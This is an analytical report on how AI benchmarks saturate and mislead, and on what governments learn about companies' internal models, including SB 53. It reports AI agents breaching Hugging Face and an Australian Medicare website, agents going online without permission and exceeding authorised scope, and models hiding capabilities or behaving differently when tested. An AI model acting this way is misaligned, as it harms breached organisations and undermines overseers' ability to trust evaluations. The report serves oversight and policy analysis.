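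Rankings by popular vote can also miss improvements. The website LMArena ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. The forecaster Wildeford argued in *GPT-5* that typical LMArena voters can't tell a good model from a great one, because every leading model is good enough for the questions they ask. Standard tests miss some changes that users do notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, it worked on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which it said "don't always show up in benchmarks".

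### How a test reaches its ceiling

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI also explains why progress seems to disappear near the top of a test. In the simplest version, every question has the same difficulty *d*, the model has ability *a*, and:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*))

Each row of the table below adds the same amount of ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
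|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1% | |
| −3 | 5% | 4 points |
| −1 | 27% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95% | 22 points |
| 5 | 99% | 4 points |

The same gain in ability lifts the score from 27% to 73% in the middle of the scale, but only from 95% to 99% near the top. On a 40-question test, that is about 18 more correct answers in the middle but fewer than two near the top, and luck alone could add or remove two. Someone who relies on the answers would still benefit from the smaller rise, because the error rate falls from about one in 21 to one in 150.

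Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, followed most of this curve in about a year. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of the test (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). OpenAI then reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, in a table that the software company Vellum reproduced.

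On the simple curve, the rise from 13% to 38% is a gain of 1.4 units of ability, and the rise from 88% to 97.6% is a gain of 1.7. The ten-point improvement may therefore have been at least as large as the 25-point one. But the estimate for Astra depends heavily on one or two problems. The test has only about 40, so 97.6% means Astra failed one. If it had failed two, its gain over Fable 5 would have been about 1.0. If it had failed none, the curve would give no upper limit on its ability.

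GPT-6 Astra later solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's Chinese-language report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Any better model will get almost the same score on it.

A harder test can reveal differences between models again, but only if it isn't too hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open math problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. Those four could still differ a good deal in ability, but their scores wouldn't show it. The test has an advantage over companies' announcements of mathematical breakthroughs because it also counts the problems that the models failed to solve.

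Log-perplexity avoids the 100% ceiling, but it measures only how well a base model predicts text.

### The limits of METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a scale that has no fixed top. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of a task, a simplified version of the curve is:

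chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.4.

The scale has no upper limit, but METR has few long tasks to test models on. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. With a *k* of 0.4, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would complete 60%. Even if all 31 tasks took 16 hours, this doubling of the horizon would add only about three successes, which is about the size of ordinary chance variation.

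In 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "now nearly saturated". In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

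The human completion times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting errors in them might reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November, so the 16-hour limit no longer applies to its newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks AI can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

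The models did much worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, so these results don't show how the companies' internal models would have done.

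### How surrounding software changes a score

A benchmark measures a model together with its harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, is an extreme example. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

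For the lower score, ARC Prize used its Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. Between moves, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. For the higher score, ARC Prize used a harness that also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the lower-scoring one. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its result in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

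OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

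ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

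Ordinary users can get the same kind of jump without a new model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex. A test that used the same simple harness throughout would have missed that improvement.

Skilled prompting can also reveal abilities that nobody had noticed. After OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. This weakens the disproof as evidence of a release gap, since a public model may have been capable of it too. But reproducing the result was easier, because the mathematician already knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI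 could find the argument.

### Safeguards and test awareness

Outsiders usually test the public version of a model, with its safeguards switched on. If a filter blocks a task, the test normally counts it as a failure. Suppose a model could complete 80% of a set of biology tasks, but its filter blocked a random half of them. It would score about 40%, and outsiders couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the ability or the filter had blocked it. Employees with an unfiltered version could still use it to complete 80% of the tasks.

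On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long professional assignments in 11 fields. Safety filters lowered some models' scores on its cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Outside evaluators can avoid this problem if they get access to a version of the model without filters, but most public testers don't have that access.

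Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The test then overstates a model's safety if the model behaves more carefully than usual, and understates its ability if the model deliberately does badly. Lovely describes experiments from December 2024 in which Apollo Research gave models a goal and told them to pursue it strongly. The models sometimes tried to hide their capabilities.

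If a model can tell when it is being tested, even a perfect result is hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorised scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time. OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is valuable if Astra would behave the same way in ordinary use, but a model could also score 0% by recognising the evaluation and staying within scope only while being tested.

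### When test scores overstate ability

A model may score well because its training data included the test problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. If training on test problems had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. Instead it solved 25% of those and 55% of the private ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the private ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that training on the problems had helped, but a comparison this small could easily miss a modest effect.

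The tests often contain errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A wrong answer key usually lowers strong models' scores because it marks their correct answers as wrong, while a lax grader raises scores by accepting wrong answers. Professional work is especially hard to grade, since there may be no single right answer. On a sample from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO.

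Tests also tend to use tidier tasks than people face at work. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Its tasks were scored automatically, involved no cooperation with others and seldom penalized mistakes. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR had rated its own longer tasks for "messiness", and they averaged 3.2 out of 16. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

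METR accepts much of this criticism. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. It has also found that models do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. Results also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

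#### Unreliable performance

METR's best-known figures, called time horizons, give the length of tasks that a model completes only half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that such a figure does not measure reliability at all. He added that METR's tasks could still measure plenty of further progress if METR required 80% or 95% success. Opus 4.5's horizon is almost five hours at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. METR replies that horizons at the two thresholds have grown at similar rates, so requiring more reliability shortens the horizons more than it changes their growth rate.

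ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks with emails, calendars and receipts, running each task three times to measure consistency. The leading agents failed more than a third of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, yet it completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three runs. If failures were random, an agent that succeeds three times out of four would get all three runs right only 42% of the time. In one task, agents overlooked a child's school pickup in 79.5% of cases.

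The ranking again depended on the harness, and Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one but lost to it in another. The researchers didn't test the developers' own consumer products, which may do better or worse.

### Does usefulness matter more than test scores?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that test scores are a poor guide to AI's practical effects. In an essay with Benedikt Ströbl, quoted by Willison (2024) in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they called the link between capability and real-world usefulness "extremely weak". They said that applications lag far behind capabilities and that people can't automate a task if the model gets it right only some of the time, giving the example of a food-delivery app that works 80% of the time. They also warned against relying on industry insiders, who have a commercial interest in what they say about progress.

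Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. The best model completed only 12% of the work in GDPx, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance task, models had to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, whereas GDPval put everything they needed in the prompt. Kapoor, who commented on METR's November results, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

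In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared test-based forecasts with data on real work inside AI companies. He estimated that AI could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Predictions based on the ECI and METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference was expected, because an expert can do a task up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders whom METR times. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the predictions would still be three to four times longer.

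AI can keep improving at real work while remaining unreliable. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the agents still made mistakes in work that appeared finished. Naam calculates that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted.

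In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Transformer argued that consumer familiarity makes AI look like what they call a "normal technology" when it is on course to be far more than that. A model's usefulness also depends on how easily someone can check its work. If a model finds a correct proof in 20% of attempts and a program can verify each one, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing a valid proof. A model with the same success rate at paying bills would be useless, because a single wrong payment does harm.

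Customers choosing a product have more use for reliability on everyday work than for the best score a model can achieve. The best score matters more when judging a model's most dangerous abilities, because one success among many failures may be enough to cause serious harm.

AI use is also uneven. OpenAI estimated that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000. AI can therefore become part of daily work at an AI company while most of the public uses it for simple questions. As TechRadar notes, though, high spending doesn't prove that the research is moving faster.

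## What does the gap do to governance?

Because of the gap, officials can learn about an accident with an internal model months after it happened. They also base rules on evidence about weaker models than the ones companies already have. They have few ways to tell whether a company is gaining unusual power, or which warnings about hidden models to believe.

### Harm before release

In 2026 several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during internal testing.

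The July attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and the internal model did most of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) first called the internal model "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model, so a rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it.

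OpenAI had warnings before the attack. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks earlier, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month before that, another team had noticed agents going online without permission. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own. It published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its models as responsible five days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of the company's own systems.

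OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings fall outside that week, so the only account of them is OpenAI's.

OpenAI took much longer to report a breach in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past runs, begun after the Hugging Face attack. It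 had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next day.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's 30 July announcement concerned three organisations and tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The table also includes the OpenAI model that posted its own benchmark results on GitHub, which Transformer says happened at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed it. All dates are in 2026, and a dash means these accounts give no date.

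| Incident | Event | Company knew | Victim or authorities knew | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Results posted on GitHub (OpenAI) | Mid-May or earlier | – | – | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics website (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (agency), 19 September (Prime Minister's office) | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | By 13 July (the attack), 21 July (who was responsible) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |

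In its technical report, OpenAI dates its knowledge of the Hugging Face incident to the day it worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, though it had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

In Australia, 97 days passed between the breach and the government's announcement. Up to 54 of those days, more than half, passed before OpenAI noticed and recorded the breach. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days later and the public five days after that. If OpenAI had emailed the agency as soon as it recorded the breach, the agency would have known about four weeks sooner, but still nearly two months after the breach.

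Because of the delay, Services Australia kept the faulty website online until 15 September, so for almost three months someone else could have used the same weakness. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had three weeks' warning before its models attacked Hugging Face.

Governments may also want to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. OpenAI had by then reportedly promised to publish, within six business days, incidents that were "ready for disclosure", but the deadline depends on when the company decides an incident is ready.

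The known damage from the Medicare hack was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious because the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Even so, American state laws on frontier AI may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

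### Rules written from old evidence

Lawmaking is slow even when companies hide nothing. Suppose officials rely on evidence that is three months old, and their rule takes effect 15 months later. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. If that continued, then by the time the rule took effect the horizon would have grown by:

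growth = 2^((3 + 15) ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23 times

Officials who had studied a model that could do one-hour tasks would be regulating models that could do 23-hour tasks.

Fifteen months isn't unusually slow. Illinois had signed its frontier AI law by late July 2026, but the law's outside audits don't begin until January 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In March 2025 METR estimated it at about seven months over the previous six years, according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 109 days using METR's previous set of tasks.

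| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's estimate in March 2025 | 6 times |
| 4 months | METR's trend as reported in November 2026 | 23 times |
| 109 days | Since 2024, METR's previous tasks | 33 times |
| 89 days | Since 2024, METR's revised tasks | 71 times |

Changing the test tasks more than doubled the projected growth, although the models and the period were mostly the same. So legislators can't get a single reliable estimate of how outdated a rule will be.

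Unreleased models make the evidence older, but slow lawmaking matters more. If the evidence comes from public models that are two months behind internal ones, it is effectively five months old instead of three, and the growth by the time the rule takes effect is 32-fold instead of 23-fold. Bringing the rule into force two months sooner would offset the difference.

Hidden acceleration is a bigger problem than the lag itself, because officials can allow for a known delay only if they know roughly how fast the technology is changing. An official who still believed in a seven-month doubling time would prepare for sixfold growth but face 23-fold growth.

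A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous, and it may not even make it 23 times as useful. Naam argues that AI's abilities on real research tasks have grown much more slowly than METR's trend implies. Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. How quickly a rule about a particular danger becomes outdated will depend on how fast the relevant ability improves, such as skill in biology or hacking, and that pace may differ a good deal from the average.

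### Forecasts that fell short

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, which limits how well officials can use forecasts to make up for old evidence. In March 2025 Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, extrapolated from the seven-month trend and expected that within about five years AI would be able to do almost any software or research engineering task that takes a professional a few days. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish test tasks that take a person about a working week.

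Astra's result covers only a limited set of test tasks, so it doesn't fulfil her forecast, but it came much sooner than the old trend implied. METR's January 2026 figures give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, a time horizon of about one hour. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, compared with the roughly 40 hours in a working week.

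Some experts did expect this. When METR published the original trend, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said it probably underestimated future progress. Others, including Matthew Barnett, thought the result overstated what AI could do. Barnett pointed out that it covered only a narrow set of software tasks. A legislator in 2025 had no easy way to tell which of them to believe.

Better disclosure helps only if people believe it. The experts who underestimated Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, including METR's own team, had public clues to it. TheZvi notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card six weeks before METR's assessment.

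Forecasts have also been too high. Naam compared OpenAI's data on real work with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and found the scenario far too optimistic about the tasks AI could do. TheZvi, using METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, concludes that progress is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be right, because Naam's comparison is about how well AI does a researcher's tasks and TheZvi's is about how fast the models are improving. Politicians can therefore find a respectable forecast to support almost any position.

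### Power that outsiders can't see

Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a company used AI to automate its own research, whoever controlled the internal model might gain economic or political power before anyone outside the company noticed.

A rough calculation shows how much automated research could speed up progress. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so a developer could reach the same performance a year later with a third of the computing power. If automated research raised the yearly gain to ninefold, the developer would make a normal year's progress in six months, since two threefold gains in a row make a ninefold gain. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models at about twice its earlier pace in October 2026, although METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency.

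Outsiders might not notice such a change. They often track AI development by watching who buys chips and builds data centres, and a company that progressed mainly by improving its software would need little new hardware. The company would have an AI workforce it could copy at will and run around the clock. Stix and colleagues suggest that it could outcompete human-run firms in almost any industry. Regulators might react too slowly, and unions would have little leverage over a company with few employees.

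Economic power could turn into political power without anyone planning it. A government might come to depend on a company's AI for intelligence analysis or military decisions, which would give the company's leaders influence that voters had not given them. A small group could also seize power deliberately. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Someone with privileged access to a very capable AI system might need far fewer accomplices.

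Several conditions would have to hold for this to happen:

- **Automation:** AI would have to do most of the research itself. At Anthropic, people still controlled it in October 2026.
- **Software progress:** The company would have to keep improving its models without many more chips. METR saw no serious bottleneck at Anthropic within a year, but had little confidence in that finding.
- **A lasting lead:** Rivals would have to stay behind. The lead among public models has changed hands about every seven weeks.
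- **Real-world effect:** Research ability would have to translate into power, although most industries also require customers, factories and permits.
- **Secrecy:** Nobody who knew about the plan could reveal it. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about unreleased models, so large companies do not keep such secrets easily.

The last condition is the hardest to maintain once a company starts using its advantage. If a firm were taking over whole industries, outsiders would see it in sales figures and hear about it from competitors. More plausibly, a company could build up an advantage in private, and outsiders would notice only when the company began to use it. Stix and colleagues also imagine an executive who shares the best model with only a few trusted researchers, which would leave far fewer people who could tell outsiders about it.

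These scenarios are hypothetical, and no public evidence suggests that a company has tried anything like them. This is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders know very little about how companies use their internal models.

### Alarm and dismissal

When nobody outside a company can check a claim about its models, people tend to judge the claim by who makes it. The Axios report of 24 November contained no test scores that legislators could examine, yet senators were demanding action within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies immediately. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress must step up, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a pause in advanced AI development. Sanders had already proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone caught developing superintelligence,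 meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Sanders' pause is based on the assumption that the employees were right, which Kelly's examiners would help to check. Neera Tanden, a former Biden adviser, argued that companies should not release technology they can't control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of it.

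Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, took the opposite view. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, he agreed that the AI companies should shut down if their models prove unsafe, but called the current fears a distraction and not a reason to regulate. He thought developers already faced enormous civil and criminal liability for any damage. Huang sells the chips these companies use, so both he and the companies have an interest in whether AI is regulated.

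President Trump had taken his position before the Axios report. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump had no interest in worrying about catastrophic risks and that agreement on federal rules was almost unimaginable that year. According to The Indian Express, Trump and Huang both rejected the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive had called for. The administration encouraged companies to police themselves, so both sides continued to argue from information that came mainly from the companies.

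The breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia are harder to dismiss than an anonymous warning, because the victims confirmed them. It can be reasonable to dismiss an anonymous warning, since employees may exaggerate and a company can profit from a reputation for powerful models. The breaches support Kelly's proposal more than an immediate pause, because they show that companies overlooked what their models were doing, without showing that nobody can control those models.

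#### The comparison with tobacco and energy companies

In March 2025 an expert group advising California on frontier AI anticipated this problem in a draft report. The group, led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, recalled how tobacco and energy companies had data that the public lacked and tried to undermine evidence of their products' risks. The group argued that independent risk assessments could have given policymakers better evidence.

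The comparison fits how information is distributed in AI. METR could tell that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration only because it had also read the private version. Readers of METR's later assessment could not evaluate most of the evidence behind it.

In one respect, governments are in a weaker position with AI companies than they were with tobacco companies. Independent doctors could study smokers even when cigarette makers withheld their own research, but nobody outside an AI company can study its internal models without permission. The companies also differ in how they talk about danger, which tobacco companies denied, whereas Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about existential risks to humanity.

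The Californian group recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, whose stricter AI safety bill the governor had vetoed the year before, called the group's draft "brilliant". Dean Ball, a prominent critic of that bill, called it "solid", though he disliked the part about thresholds based on computing power. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree on collecting better evidence.

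### Could governments manage anyway?

The incidents of 2026 did become public, most within a few months. Hugging Face published its account five days after the attack. OpenAI searched its records and reported a breach that the Australian government had apparently missed. The publicity led Australia to set up a taskforce and plan AI safety legislation for 2027, and it led Alabama's attorney general to send OpenAI a subpoena. OpenAI says that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that it rose faster after the Hugging Face attack.

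This record is encouraging, but it includes only the incidents that someone found. Hugging Face noticed a large attack on its own servers. Services Australia learned about a smaller one from OpenAI, which had to look for it. If a developer never searches its records, a small breach may go unnoticed, and nobody can estimate how many such cases there are.

Governments can also know more than the public. OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia's security staff, and the largest developers file confidential reports in California. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Private briefings let companies share details that would help attackers or competitors if published. But the briefings help only if they reach the right people. Australia's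 AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Legislators and voters who don't see the briefings also can't tell whether officials are acting on them sensibly.

Lawmakers can also write rules for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. The Californian group argued that policy should draw on prediction as well as past harm, and called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks when officials gather their evidence, and the rule will apply to any model that can do 32-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, they will reach the threshold after five doublings, or 20 months. If the rule takes 18 months from evidence to enforcement, it will be in force two months before then.

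If the doubling time is 89 days, models will cross the threshold in less than 15 months, more than three months before the rule takes effect. The rule would still apply to every later model, and to the early ones if companies were still using them. A rule with a high threshold therefore stays useful much longer than one that describes the technology available when it was written, which makes it the best answer to the problem of old evidence.

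Someone still has to establish when a model has crossed the threshold. Before release, only the developer can do that, unless it gives an outsider access. The tests are also becoming less reliable for the strongest models, as Kinniment and colleagues found even for public models. OpenAI has argued that the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI publishes its own figures voluntarily and could stop at any time.

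## What must companies tell governments about internal models today?

As of December 2026, California requires the largest frontier developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may go further, but it is unclear whether the Act covers internal models. American federal law requires no report.

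A hypothetical company can show how much each government would learn. It has $2 billion in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that lawmakers count to measure the size of a training run. The company never sells the model, but from January to June 2027, staff in all four offices use it to write code for AI experiments.

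### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company in the example qualifies. SB 53 sets no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule.

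The company would never have to publish a system card for the research model. SB 53 requires a public report on a model's risks only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Use by employees doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model.

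Under the act, the company must also publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but the framework is general and need not mention any particular model. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. On the default schedule, the state would receive two summaries while staff were using the research model.

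SB 53 doesn't list what those summaries must contain, so the company could leave out the model's name, its test scores and the number of people using it. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

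That list of dangers does not include faster AI research. Even if the research model sped up development as much as AI appears to have done at Anthropic, the company would have to report the speedup only if its own assessment linked it to one of the listed dangers. California could therefore receive every summary on time without learning that progress inside the company had accelerated.

The public can't request the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The act allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries, so the Legislature may never see them.

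A company that fails to send a compliant summary faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The damage to a company's reputation from such a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

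#### Which incidents count

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, even if the model has never left the company. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only four kinds of event count:

- **Access to weights:** someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
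- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, causes actual harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's servers isn't a reportable incident by itself. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics website fits the definition even less well. According to the committee's analysis, the late amendments had limited some kinds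 of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Even if the Medicare breach had qualified for reporting under SB 53, the law might not have helped the victim much. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to California's government, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to warn an organisation attacked by its model.

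### New York

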